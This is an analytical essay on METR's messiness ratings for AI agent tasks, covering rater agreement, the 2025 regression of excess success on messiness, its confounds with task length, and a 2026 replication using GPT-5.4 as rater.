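The gap affects how to interpret METR's main finding, because random rating errors tend to make the link between messiness and success look weaker than it is. Errors that depend on the results can make it look stronger. For example, a rater who remembers that agents failed a task may be more likely to decide that it gave them no way to check their answer, and the ratings would then partly reflect the failures they are supposed to explain. Raters can avoid this by rating the tasks before they see how any agent performed. Knowing how long people took could bias raters in a similar way, since a ten-hour task may seem messier.

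### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two raters give the same mark. For factors that are mostly absent, the result is misleadingly high. Suppose two raters judge 100 tasks for one factor:

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: present | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Rater A: absent | 4 | 87 | 91 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

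The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 tasks, but in 87 of those neither marked the factor as present. At least one rater marked it in 13 tasks, and both did in only five.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater made the same number of marks but placed them at random. In the example, both would mark the same task as present 0.8% of the time (0.09 × 0.09) and as absent 82.8% of the time (0.91 × 0.91), so $p_e$ is 83.6%. The raters could therefore exceed chance agreement by at most 16.4 percentage points. They exceeded it by 8.4, so kappa is 8.4 / 16.4, or 0.51.

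A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.51 is moderate agreement, as is any value between 0.41 and 0.60. If raters agreed this well on all 16 factors, and every factor were as rare as this one, they would disagree on about 1.3 factors per task, while the average task would score only 1.4. A researcher could still use such scores to compare groups of tasks, but could not rely on the score of any one task.

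METR's raters marked factors as present more often, about 20% of the time. Two people marking factors at random at that rate would agree on at least 68% of the ratings, so a raw agreement of 80% on METR's tasks would be at most 12 percentage points better than chance.

If rater A in the example had marked no task as messy, the two raters would still agree on 91 of the 100 tasks, but kappa would be zero because that much agreement would be expected by chance.

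Kappa has drawbacks too. Equally careful raters can get quite different values on a rare factor and a common one. If the factor in the table were present in about half the tasks, with 46 joint marks of "present", 46 of "absent" and the same eight disagreements, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.51. For a rare factor, kappa also depends on very few tasks. If the raters in the table had both marked two of the disputed tasks as present, kappa would rise from 0.51 to 0.67. If neither rater ever marks the factor, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. This would probably happen with self-improvement on many sets of tasks.

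A useful report would therefore give both kappa and the four counts in the table for each factor. With three raters, researchers can calculate kappa for each pair and average the results.

### Agreement on the total

Most uses of messiness ratings rely on the total score, so researchers should also check how well raters agree on it. Basic kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a six-point one. For totals, it makes more sense to measure how closely one rater's scores follow another's, for example with a correlation.

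This is where it matters how many people rated each task. If raters are equally good and make independent errors, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters, where $r$ is the correlation between any two of them:

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between raters is 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.75, and reaching 0.9 would take nine raters. If METR's three raters all marked every task, their combined scores could be fairly dependable even though each rater was not. If they divided the tasks among themselves, each score is only as reliable as a single rater.

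Dividing the tasks among raters is also risky because some raters give higher scores than others. Suppose one rater always gives two points more than another. Their scores correlate perfectly, and if both rated every task, averaging their scores would do no harm. But if each rated half of the tasks, the first rater's half would look two points messier just because of who rated it, and two points is more than half of METR's average score.

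### What similar ratings suggest

METR has checked another kind of judgment more closely and found reason for caution. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models and 47 written by human programmers, without knowing which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them.

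Some of the difference is not rater error, because the reviewers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and a project's standards can change. But the reviewers were experts judging work in their own project, and they still rejected about a third of what it had approved. METR's messiness raters had less evidence, since some factors require them to guess how a person or an agent would do.

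METR also asked the reviewers what percentage of the way each change was to being acceptable. The accepted human changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them were rated 80% or higher. So the reviewers mostly thought the changes were nearly right, and their verdicts differed from the original ones because they had to turn "nearly right" into yes or no. METR concluded that personal judgment matters most in the last stretch before acceptance. Messiness marks have the same weakness because they also turn a matter of degree into yes or no.

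To allow for this noise, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. If the reviewers accept 34% of a model's changes, the model gets an adjusted score of 50%. Researchers have no such correction for messiness ratings because no set of tasks has marks that everyone accepts as correct. They could create such a set by having several experts agree on the marks for perhaps 20 tasks, then mix those tasks into each rater's work.

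The 68% figure cannot be turned into a meaningful kappa, because the projects had accepted all 47 changes and kappa is zero when one rater always says yes, whatever the other says. A proper test would have included rejected changes. METR also cannot measure how well its reviewers agree with one another, because no two of them judged the same change. Two of the four worked on the same project, but METR divided its changes between them at random, which spreads any difference in strictness evenly over the models.

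Agreement can also look misleadingly high when a factor is very common, not just when it is rare. In its earlier review of 15 code changes, METR marked 14 for inadequate tests, so a careless reviewer who marked every change for this fault would have matched METR's marks 93% of the time. METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair each change, and called these estimates very rough and subjective. The people who made them had not written the original code and had to compare each change with a human solution.

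### When raters share a mistake

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues that annotators screened in 2024 for clear descriptions and fair tests. The annotators also estimated how long each fix would take, and Kwa and colleagues tested a few of the estimates by paying people to do the work. Four tasks that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks that they had put at one to four hours took two to three hours.

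The estimates for short tasks were too low partly because annotators had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR's baseliners were new to it. Annotators could all have agreed on "under 15 minutes" and been right about the engineer but wrong about the baseliners. Raters face a similar difficulty with METR's factor for irreversible mistakes, because they have to guess how an imagined person of below-average ability would do. METR could check some of these guesses against its screen recordings of baseliners, although they are probably better than the imagined person.

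The other part of the 2024 check, on clear descriptions and fair tests, is the closest counterpart to a messiness rating for underspecification. Its results held up in one small review, in which METR's reviewers looked at 31 AI-written changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample is too small to show that such cases are rare overall. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes similar faults in SWE-bench Verified and other coding benchmarks. People wrote the original issues for human collaborators, who could discuss them at length, so the description, the accepted code and the tests do not always match. Some tests are too strict because they were written to check one particular solution.

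A rater who reads only the description cannot find these faults, because a description can be clear and still omit something that the tests require. Several raters would then agree that the task is well specified, and all of them would be wrong. Raters also need to see how the program scores the task to judge METR's factors for unstated scoring rules and implicit requirements.

### Getting raters to agree

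Raters need enough information about each task. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used an AI model as its rater and gave it the same access to each task that an agent would have. Its author suggests that a model solution might also have helped, for example in judging how much original thinking a task needs. The author checked some of the marks by hand, but the definitions were vague and the author didn't know the tasks well enough to be confident. Human raters have the same two problems, but they can avoid the second by opening the task, reading the scoring program and looking at a successful solution before they mark anything.

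To clarify the definitions, two or more raters can mark 20 tasks independently, compare their marks factor by factor, discuss each difference and rewrite the definitions that caused it. They then need to measure agreement on tasks they have not discussed, because discussing the first 20 inflates agreement on them. The doubtful cases make good examples for later raters. Zhou and colleagues gave examples for every level of their graded scales, whereas METR's list has none for several of its factors.

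Some of METR's definitions contain more than one question. The factor for non-explicit scoring, for example, requires both that the instructions leave out a scoring rule and that this makes the agent unsure what to do. In the payment task, two raters would agree on the first point but differ on the second. If they recorded the two answers separately, researchers could easily find the disagreement and still combine the answers into a single mark afterwards.

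Raters could also record how sure they are. METR had its code reviewers rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10, and messiness raters could do the same or choose "doubtful" as a third option. Researchers could then report a range, such as 4 to 10 for the payment task, instead of one number. Writing a short reason for each mark takes more time, but it lets a second person see whether raters disagree because of the definition or because one of them missed a fact.

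Paying raters for good work also helps. METR paid its code reviewers by the hour and added a bonus if other reviewers judged their work to be high quality. A bonus for matching the other raters would be worse for messiness ratings, because the safest way to earn it would be to mark every rare factor as absent.

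## Testing whether the score predicts success at a fixed human task length

Human task length already predicts success, so messiness ratings are useful only if they improve that prediction. The direct test is to compare messier and tidier tasks of the same length, but few of the 97 HCAST tasks have a close match in length. Kwa and colleagues instead used METR's logistic curve, which predicts each agent's success rate for a task of any length. They compared agents' actual success on each task with the predicted rate and checked whether the gap changed with the messiness score.

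### Two versions of excess success

Kwa and colleagues call this gap excess success. It is negative when an agent does worse than the task's length predicts. They define it in two ways under the same name. In their chart of messiness, it is the observed success rate minus the predicted one. In an appendix on whether different models find the same tasks hard, they divide that difference by the predicted rate:

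$$\text{difference} = S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{predicted}} \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{predicted}}}{S_{\text{predicted}}}$$

The table applies both versions to a hypothetical agent with a 60-minute time horizon and the average slope.

| Human task length | Predicted success | Observed success | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% | 73% | −13 points | −15% |
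| 4 hours | 23% | 10% | −13 points | −57% |
| 30 hours | 5% | 50% | +45 points | +900% |

The agent's success rate is 13 points lower than expected on both of the shorter tasks. As a ratio, the shortfall is nearly four times as large on the four-hour task, because the agent's expected success rate there is much lower. A manager who wants to know how many of 100 tasks will come back unfinished needs the difference, which is 13 more failures in either case. The ratio is better for measuring what share of the agent's expected successes was lost.

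Each version has a weakness on long tasks. The ratio cannot go below −100%, but it can become very large when the predicted rate is tiny, as in the 30-hour row, so a few unexpected successes can dominate an average. The difference stays within 100 points, but it is small when weak agents fail. For example, an agent with a five-minute horizon has a predicted success rate of about 3% on a four-hour task, so it can fall at most about three points short, however messy the task is.

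The size of the effect, measured as a difference in success rates and averaged over models, therefore depends on which models are included. Among the models from 2023 onwards that Kwa and colleagues tested, average success on HCAST ranged from 23% for the first version of GPT-4 to 65% for o3. A group of only the weaker models would show a smaller effect of messiness on long tasks, because their success rates on those tasks are already so low.

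Chance matters too, because METR runs each agent on each task only about eight times. An agent whose true success rate is 23% will fail all eight runs 12% of the time, which looks like a shortfall of 23 points. Excess success for one agent on one task therefore means very little, but averaging over models and looking at many tasks removes much of this noise.

Neither version measures all the harm that messiness does, because excess success captures only the difficulty for agents beyond what the task's human length predicts. Suppose a changing environment makes a one-hour task take people two hours, and the hypothetical agent's predicted success falls from 50% to 35%. If its observed success also falls to 35%, its excess success is zero, even though the change made the agent less likely to succeed.

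### The 2025 result

On the HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that excess success fell as messiness rose, with a slope of −0.081 and an R² of 0.251. They describe this as a reduction in average success of roughly 8.1% for each extra point of messiness. This means 8.1 percentage points, because the slope belongs to the chart that plots the difference.

The two readings give similar answers for short tasks but quite different ones for long tasks. One more point of messiness lowers a predicted success rate of 86% to 78% if the figure means percentage points, and to 79% if it means a share of the predicted rate. A predicted rate of 23% falls to 15% on the first reading and 21% on the second. Someone who wrongly used the second reading would conclude that messiness hardly matters for tasks well beyond an agent's horizon.

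Kwa and colleagues say the straight line is only an approximation, meant to give an intuitive idea of the size of the effect. It clearly fails in places. For example, on this line, three extra points would lower the agent's success on the four-hour task from 23% to slightly below zero.

The slope compares tasks with one another, so a score of 3 does not mean that a task falls 24 points below its predicted rate. The average HCAST or RE-Bench task scores 3.2, and METR's curve already reflects how agents do on tasks of about that messiness. A regression line passes through the average of the data, so if excess success averages about zero across the collection, the line puts a completely clean task about 26 points above its predicted rate and a task with a score of 8 about 39 points below.

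An R² of 0.251 means that the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks, which is respectable for 16 equally weighted yes-or-no marks. If a forecaster already knew a task's length, learning its messiness score would reduce their typical error by only about 13% (one minus the square root of 0.749). According to the online commenter's calculation, length alone explains about half of the variation in success within HCAST, so the score would explain roughly another eighth.

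### How precise the slope is

Kwa and colleagues do not publish a margin of error for the slope. The ranges below are not METR's. They come from putting the published slope $b$, the R² and the number of tasks $n$ into the standard formula for the standard error of a regression with one predictor:

$$SE = |b|\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2\,(n-2)}}$$

Treating the 97 HCAST tasks as independent gives a standard error of 0.014 and a 95% range of about −0.05 to −0.11. This overstates the precision, because the tasks belong to only 46 families, and a family may consist of the same puzzle at several levels of difficulty. Tasks in a family are likely to have similar messiness scores and to be easy or hard for the same agents for the same reasons. Counting each family as a single observation raises the standard error to 0.021 and widens the range to about −0.04 to −0.12.

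The best estimate of the uncertainty is between the two. METR takes a middle position when it fits time horizons. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

Zero is well outside both ranges, so luck in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation for the result. But the wider range allows an effect of anywhere from 4 to 12 points of success per point of messiness. For two tasks three points apart in messiness, the gap in success could be anywhere from 12 to 37 points, and that uncertainty matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to give an agent the messier task.

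METR could calculate a better range for the messiness slope with the method it uses for time horizons. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks from each chosen family and runs from each chosen task. It refits the curve to the new sample, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method would take the families into account and would not assume, as the simple formula does, that the scatter is equal at every score. That assumption is doubtful because weak agents' results have a floor.

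Random errors in the ratings also flatten the slope. Some of the tasks with the highest recorded scores are there because a rater scored them too high. Their true scores are closer to average, so agents do better on them than the recorded scores would suggest. The standard correction is to divide the observed slope by the reliability of the scores. If the reliability were 0.7, a task recorded as three points messier than average would really be about 2.1 points messier. The shortfall of 24 percentage points in success would then correspond to 2.1 points of messiness, and the slope would be about −0.12 instead of −0.081.

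METR published no measure of rater agreement, so the reliability of 0.7 is only an example. At a reliability of 0.9 the corrected slope would be −0.09, and at 0.5 it would be −0.16. The correction accounts only for random rating errors, not for any bias from raters knowing the agents' results.

### How well the comparison holds length fixed

Messier tasks tend to be longer, so comparing messy tasks with clean ones partly compares long tasks with short ones. Excess success has to remove this effect of length, and the accuracy of the human times and the fitted curve limits how well it can do this.

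The human times are imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. If a task really takes an hour but METR records it as 20 minutes, the hypothetical agent succeeds half the time, as expected for a one-hour task, but its predicted success rate is 72%. The timing error alone produces a shortfall of 22 percentage points, nearly as much as three points on the messiness score. Averaging several baseliners' times is more accurate than using a single time, but many tasks have few baseliners.

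Because messier tasks usually take longer, timing errors can lead the regression to attribute an effect of length to messiness. If two tasks are both recorded at one hour, and one has a messiness score of 1 and the other a score of 6, the hour is more likely to be an underestimate for the second task. Agents will then seem to do badly on that task for its length, and the regression will attribute this to messiness. If timing errors were unrelated to messiness, they would add scatter and lower the R² but leave the slope about right.

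METR measures task length from successful attempts only, which could have a similar result. If a task allows a limited number of guesses, many people may fail it, and the recorded time comes from those who were quick or lucky. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that treating a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that would increase the measured lengths. If the increase were larger for messy tasks, their predicted success rates would fall and some of the messiness effect would disappear. But baseliners often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task, so counting every failure this way would overestimate task lengths.

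The shape of the curve is another source of error. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a term that penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. A curve that is too shallow predicts too much success on tasks longer than the agent's horizon and too little on shorter ones. Because the messy tasks are mostly long, this would give them negative excess success even if messiness did no harm. The error was probably small, since lowering the hypothetical agent's slope from 0.87 to 0.80 raises its predicted success on a four-hour task only from 23% to 25%.

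Occasional failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, by changing its results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The curve became much steeper, and the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. For some models, then, a few careless mistakes on easy tasks can change the predicted success rate on every long task.

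These errors could account for some of the slope but probably not all of it. Suppose half the tasks are long and half short, the long ones average two points higher on messiness, and messiness scores within each half have a standard deviation of 1.5. If messiness had no effect and the curve were 10 percentage points too high for every long task and 10 too low for every short one, the regression would still give a slope of about −0.03. A slope of −0.081 would require errors of about 26 percentage points in each direction. Kwa and colleagues describe the fit as fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between the very short SWAA tasks and the rest, so errors that large are unlikely.

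There is also reason to think the slope is too shallow. Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve for length first and then looked for an effect of messiness in what remained. If long tasks are also messy, agents' success falls with length partly because of messiness, and the curve already includes that part. METR acknowledges the general problem that the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence its results, and it mentions messiness as one way tasks vary.

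In the simplest case, with straight lines throughout and a correlation of $r$ between length and messiness, the second step finds only a share $1 - r^2$ of the true effect. With a correlation of 0.5, it would find three quarters, and the true slope would be about −0.11. Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating both effects at once:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t) - c\,m$$

This is METR's formula rewritten in terms of the odds, with an added term in which $m$ is the messiness score and $c$ is the effect of one point. It also keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100%. It cannot correct for wrong human times, and it will have difficulty separating the effects of length and messiness where nearly every long task is messy and nearly every short one is clean. No statistical method can separate the two effects if length and messiness always occur together.

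### Factors chosen with current models in mind

Kwa and colleagues warn that their factors are "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They say the link between messiness and poor performance may look stronger than it should because they picked properties they expected models to struggle with.

Part of the problem is that the regression to some extent repeats what the researchers had already seen. Two hard tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", had helped to suggest the idea of messiness. The factors for limited resources and missing checks fit these tasks, and METR then tested the factors on a collection that included both.

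A rough calculation shows how much those two examples could matter. The messiness scores have an average of 3.2 and a maximum of 8, so 1.8 is a reasonable guess for their standard deviation. Suppose that five tasks from such families score 7 each, and that agents fall 40 points short on all of them. Without those five tasks, the slope would still be −0.073, or −0.057 if agents fell 60 points short. The examples that inspired the idea could therefore make the effect look larger, but they could hardly create it alone. Selection is still a concern beyond these two families, because impressions from many transcripts influenced the whole list.

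METR could have avoided the circularity by writing the factors after reading runs from half of the families and testing them on the other half. With 23 families instead of 46 and the same R², however, the 95% range would widen to about −0.02 to −0.14. The effect would still be negative, but the range would be too wide to be of much practical use.

Selection against current models also means that the score may go out of date, because a property that makes tasks hard for one generation of models may make little difference for the next. Kwa and colleagues expect adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released long before or after their study. In METR's later results, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at the second level of symbolic regression, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 83% of its attempts. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*,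 a 2026 analysis with a different list of factors, found little connection between its factors and the success of newer agents.

A single reversal proves little, since results were mixed on the other five published tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered. Opus 4.6 improved greatly on four machine learning problems from RE-Bench but still failed every attempt at a research question that Opus 4.5 had also failed. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation tasks. Still, the reversal shows how quickly a task that researchers considered typically messy can stop being difficult.

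### Scores above 8 and factors that hardly occur

Since no task scores above 8, the regression has no data on very messy work, such as writing a good research paper. Extending the line from the average score of 3.2 to 12, the middle of METR's range for such a paper, would put success 71 percentage points below the predicted rate. A predicted rate of 86% would fall to 15%, and any predicted rate under 71% would become negative. Success rates can't be negative, so the true relationship must flatten out somewhere, but the data don't show where.

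Even below 8, the slope is an average over factors that may have very different effects. If the factors occur independently, each factor's weight in that average is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of tasks that have the factor. A factor present in half of the tasks therefore counts about 13 times as much as one present in 2% of them, and a factor that no task has does not count at all.

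Suppose that four factors are each present in half of the tasks and the other twelve are each present in a tenth. The average score is then 3.2, the same as METR's. The slope would be −0.081 if every factor lowered agents' success rate by 8.1 percentage points, but also if the four common factors each lowered it by 17 points and the twelve rare ones had no effect. The total score can't be used to distinguish these two cases, yet a task whose messiness comes entirely from rare factors would be harder for agents in the first case and no harder in the second.

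This matters in practice because the factors that METR's tasks lack are among the most common in ordinary jobs. Manual scoring and real-time coordination can have added few points, if any, to the tasks' messiness scores, so the slope gives almost no information about how success changes when a person judges the result or an agent has to work with others. Subtracting 8.1 points from the predicted success rate for each of these factors is therefore a guess.

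The same applies to the seven RE-Bench tasks, for a different reason. The raters scored them, but the published slope is for HCAST. The RE-Bench tasks could not have added much because they vary so little. They all count as eight hours long, so they would all have had the same predicted success rate for a given agent, and most models before o3 succeeded on 11% of them or fewer.

### What different models find hard

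The messiness score is one attempt to explain why some tasks are unusually hard for their length. A separate result in Kwa and colleagues' paper shows that the same tasks tend to be unusually hard for different models. Kwa and colleagues compared success rates across tasks for each pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.71. Task length would produce a positive correlation, since long tasks are hard for every model. When they repeated the comparison with excess success, in its ratio form, the correlation fell to 0.38.

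When one model does worse on a task than the task's length predicts, other models tend to do worse too. If length were the only factor affecting all the models, the second correlation would be close to zero, because only luck in the runs and peculiarities of each model would remain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that other shared factors help explain which tasks the models succeed on.

Messiness is one possible explanation, but there are at least three others. Companies train their models on similar material, so the models probably share gaps in knowledge. Errors in the human time estimates affect every model in the same direction, because a task that METR timed too short will look too hard for all of them. Models may also have seen the solutions to some tasks during training.

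Witkin's figures make memorisation worth considering. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families. Of those, 11 consist of tasks with public solutions, and another 10 consist of tasks that are public without their solutions. If models had memorised answers, they would all do unusually well on the same tasks. This could be mistaken for an effect of messiness, because puzzles with published solutions often come from competitions and probably have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. Clean tasks would then look easier partly because models had seen them before.

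METR's check is somewhat reassuring. METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its later collection as having a published description and solution. When it left out all the published tasks, most models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a 40% drop that METR attributes almost entirely to the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the collection's public tasks. The check does not cover every puzzle that is publicly available elsewhere, and nobody has published the messiness slope with such tasks removed.

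The correlation of 0.38 between any two models' excess success also helps estimate how much the messiness score leaves unexplained. By the formula used for the reliability of several raters, the average excess success of ten models would have a reliability of 0.86, so most of the variation in that average reflects lasting differences between tasks that affect models in general. Messiness explains a quarter of the variation, which is under a third of this shared part. The comparison is loose, because the correlation uses the ratio and the slope uses the difference, but it suggests that the score omits or poorly measures most of what makes a task unexpectedly hard for AI.

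### Witkin's case for the messiest half

On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had levelled off.

Witkin thinks the level of the success rates matters more than the trend. In METR's chart of the messier half of the tasks, no model has a success rate above 30%. He considers that half more realistic, so he sees "a strong case" for treating the chart as METR's main result. He also thinks the study would have had much less impact if METR had publicised that chart instead.

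The weakness of this argument is that the chart splits the tasks by messiness without holding length fixed, and the messier half is also the longer half. Suppose the messier half were all three-hour tasks and the cleaner half all 20-minute tasks. The hypothetical agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 28% of the messier half and 72% of the cleaner half, even if messiness made no difference. These lengths are invented, but they show that length alone could produce a figure under 30%. Some of Witkin's alternative headline, perhaps most of it, reflects the fact that agents do worse on longer tasks, which METR's main graph already shows.

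Messiness still explains some of the gap in success rates. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8, the averages of the two halves differ by about 2.9 points. At 8.1 percentage points of success per point of messiness, agents would do about 23 percentage points worse on the messier half even if its tasks were no longer than the others. A chart by Kwa and colleagues divides the tasks by both length and messiness, and the messier tasks have lower success rates there too. Messier and cleaner tasks may still differ in length within each group, since "under an hour" includes tasks of two minutes and of fifty. Witkin is therefore right that METR's time horizons would probably be shorter if all of its tasks were as messy as those in the messier half.

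He could respond that this reply relies on METR's human times, which he considers worthless. In answers to readers on Transformer, the site that published his article, he says the graph is too noisy for an update based on it to be better than a coin flip, so it should not change anyone's views unless they still doubt that AI is improving at software engineering.

The times are noisy, but not noisy enough to defeat this reply. HCAST task lengths span a factor of 1,800, and most timing errors are within a factor of three or four. If a single baseliner timed a task that truly takes 20 minutes and another timed one that truly takes three hours, METR's model of the noise implies that their times would put the two tasks in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. Witkin's complaint that the baseliners are unrepresentative and paid by the hour is a better reason to doubt the exact lengths than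 to doubt which tasks are longer.

Average success on the messier half of the tasks depends on which lengths METR happened to include. If METR added 50 messy tasks of ten minutes each, the average would rise sharply without any agent having improved. This makes it a poor measure of how agents do on tasks that are both long and messy. If real projects are like that, an employer has good reason to want such a measure without holding length fixed, since they care how often agents fail, whatever the reason.

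A time horizon calculated from messy tasks alone would solve this problem and come closer to what Witkin wants, but METR has too little data to do it well. METR says the study's data are insufficient for some analyses of subsets because it did only as much expensive work on tasks and human times as it needed for the main result. It describes the margins of error without the SWAA tasks as very wide, even with all the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks included. Using only the messier half of those tasks would make the margins wider, and because that half has few short tasks, METR would have little evidence of where agents' success begins to decline.

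## Repeating the test on newer agents with an AI model as rater

Kwa and colleagues expected their adjustment for messiness to work less well on models released long after their study. The closest thing to a check is the 2026 LessWrong study mentioned earlier. Its author had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate METR's tasks on about 25 factors, then compared the ratings with the results of four agents far stronger than those in the 2025 study. Hardly any factor made a detectable difference. The author calls this mostly a null result, but still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than at others.

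### Greenblatt's hypothesis

The study was meant to explain this unevenness, which researchers call the capabilities spike. In a prominent explanation, Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that agents do best on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

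On such a task, the agent can write tests and keep improving its program against them until its budget runs out. Agents often make poor choices and have trouble recognising them, but here a bad choice does little harm because the next round of tests exposes it. Easy checking also lets AI companies train models on similar problems beforehand.

Some tasks have only the second advantage, because the company can check the answer but the agent cannot check it during the run. Greenblatt thinks agents do much worse on these tasks than on tasks they can check themselves. He thinks they do only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, the agent's ability to check its work matters more than the training.

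In spring 2026 he estimated that the time horizon on his favoured kind of task was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be about four times as long. In his own trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects. On a hard AI research problem, where they lacked good ideas, they did between a few days and a little over a week of work. These are one person's judgments about projects he does not identify, so the factor of 20 is very rough.

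MirrorCode, a set of tasks that METR built with Epoch AI, supports the general picture. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. METR suggested that agents do well on MirrorCode because each task has a precise specification that they can check, or because companies already train models on similar tasks. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggests another reason, that such projects are easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole.

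Greenblatt's claim is mainly about how METR's tasks differ from other tasks. The LessWrong study examined whether the same properties explain why some of METR's tasks are harder than others.

### What GPT-5.4 marked

The author placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment with the tools an agent would have. Its instructions were to explore the task without solving it, then mark each factor, explain the mark and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The most important factors were:

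| Factor | Present if |
|---|---|
| Cheap checking of the score | The agent can learn its exact score cheaply and as often as it likes |
| Cheap checking of a stand-in | The agent can do the same with a good substitute for the score, such as a test set it builds itself |
| Cheap resetting | The agent cannot get into a state that is hard to recover from |
| No backtracking | The agent is unlikely to have to discard a partly working solution and start on a different one |
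| Close to training data | The task resembles the coding, debugging and data analysis that companies probably train models on |
| No new ideas | Every idea the agent needs is on the internet or in the task's materials |
| Only known approaches | The agent can succeed by combining methods it already knows how to carry out, at least roughly |

The last two are easy to confuse. If an agent knows that a certain attack on a code exists but doesn't know the steps, the task needs no new idea but does not count as using only known approaches. The invented payment task from earlier would fail both "cheap checking of the score" and "cheap resetting", because the agent has only 20 trial payments.

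The study also used rules to combine factors. To count as Greenblatt's kind of task, a task must be software engineering, have at least an easily measured proxy for the score, and need no new ideas. Another combination covers tasks that an agent can solve by gradual improvement with known approaches, as well as tasks too routine to need it. Several other factors concern how the work can be divided, such as whether the longest part of a task takes an expert less than 5% of the total time.

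### Three measures and a correction

For each agent and task, the author subtracted the observed success rate from the rate METR's curve predicts, which gives excess success with the sign reversed. The author averaged this gap over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). The analysis excluded the very short SWAA tasks because they are usually trivial for recent models.

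The study compared each factor with the gap in three ways:

- **Correlation** measures how closely the factor's mark, 0 or 1, follows the size of the gap.
- **Mean difference** is the average gap on tasks without the factor minus the average on tasks with it.
- **Sign discrimination** sets aside tasks with a gap near zero and measures how well the factor predicts whether agents did better or worse than expected on the rest.

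On all three, a positive value means that tasks with the factor are easier for agents than their length suggests. If agents did 5 points better than predicted on tasks with a factor and 3 points worse than predicted on the others, the mean difference would be 8 points.

Before seeing the full results, the author preregistered three factors as most promising and a wider set as worth testing. Preregistration prevents a researcher from testing every factor and then presenting the successful ones as the original prediction. The author had already adjusted the factors, instructions and measures using a small subset of tasks. Any resulting bias would probably favour finding an effect, so it is unlikely to explain why the study found so little.

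To limit false positives from testing many factors, the study widened its confidence intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 25 factors, the threshold for each would be 0.2%. The author notes that this is harsh because it ignores overlap between factors, and several of the checking factors are nearly the same.

The three most promising factors had small effects with wide intervals, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. In the wider set, "only known approaches" was the one factor with a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of the three measures. Even without the correction, few factors would have been significant, and some of those also had the opposite effect.

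### How the two studies differ

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two contractors and a researcher | GPT-5.4 |
| Factors | 16, nearly all expected to make tasks harder | About 25, mostly expected to make tasks easier |
| What it tested | The total | Each factor separately, and some combinations |
| Tasks in the main result | 97 from HCAST | HCAST and RE-Bench, which now have 162 tasks between them |
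| Agents | Models up to o3 | Four models with far longer time horizons |
| Result | Success falls about 8 points per factor | Small effects, one of them barely significant |

Both lists cover checking, resetting and novelty. The new list has no factors for changing environments, adversaries, real-time coordination or unstated scoring rules, so the new study could not have shown whether those still hurt agents. In that sense, it tests a related idea rather than repeating METR's study.

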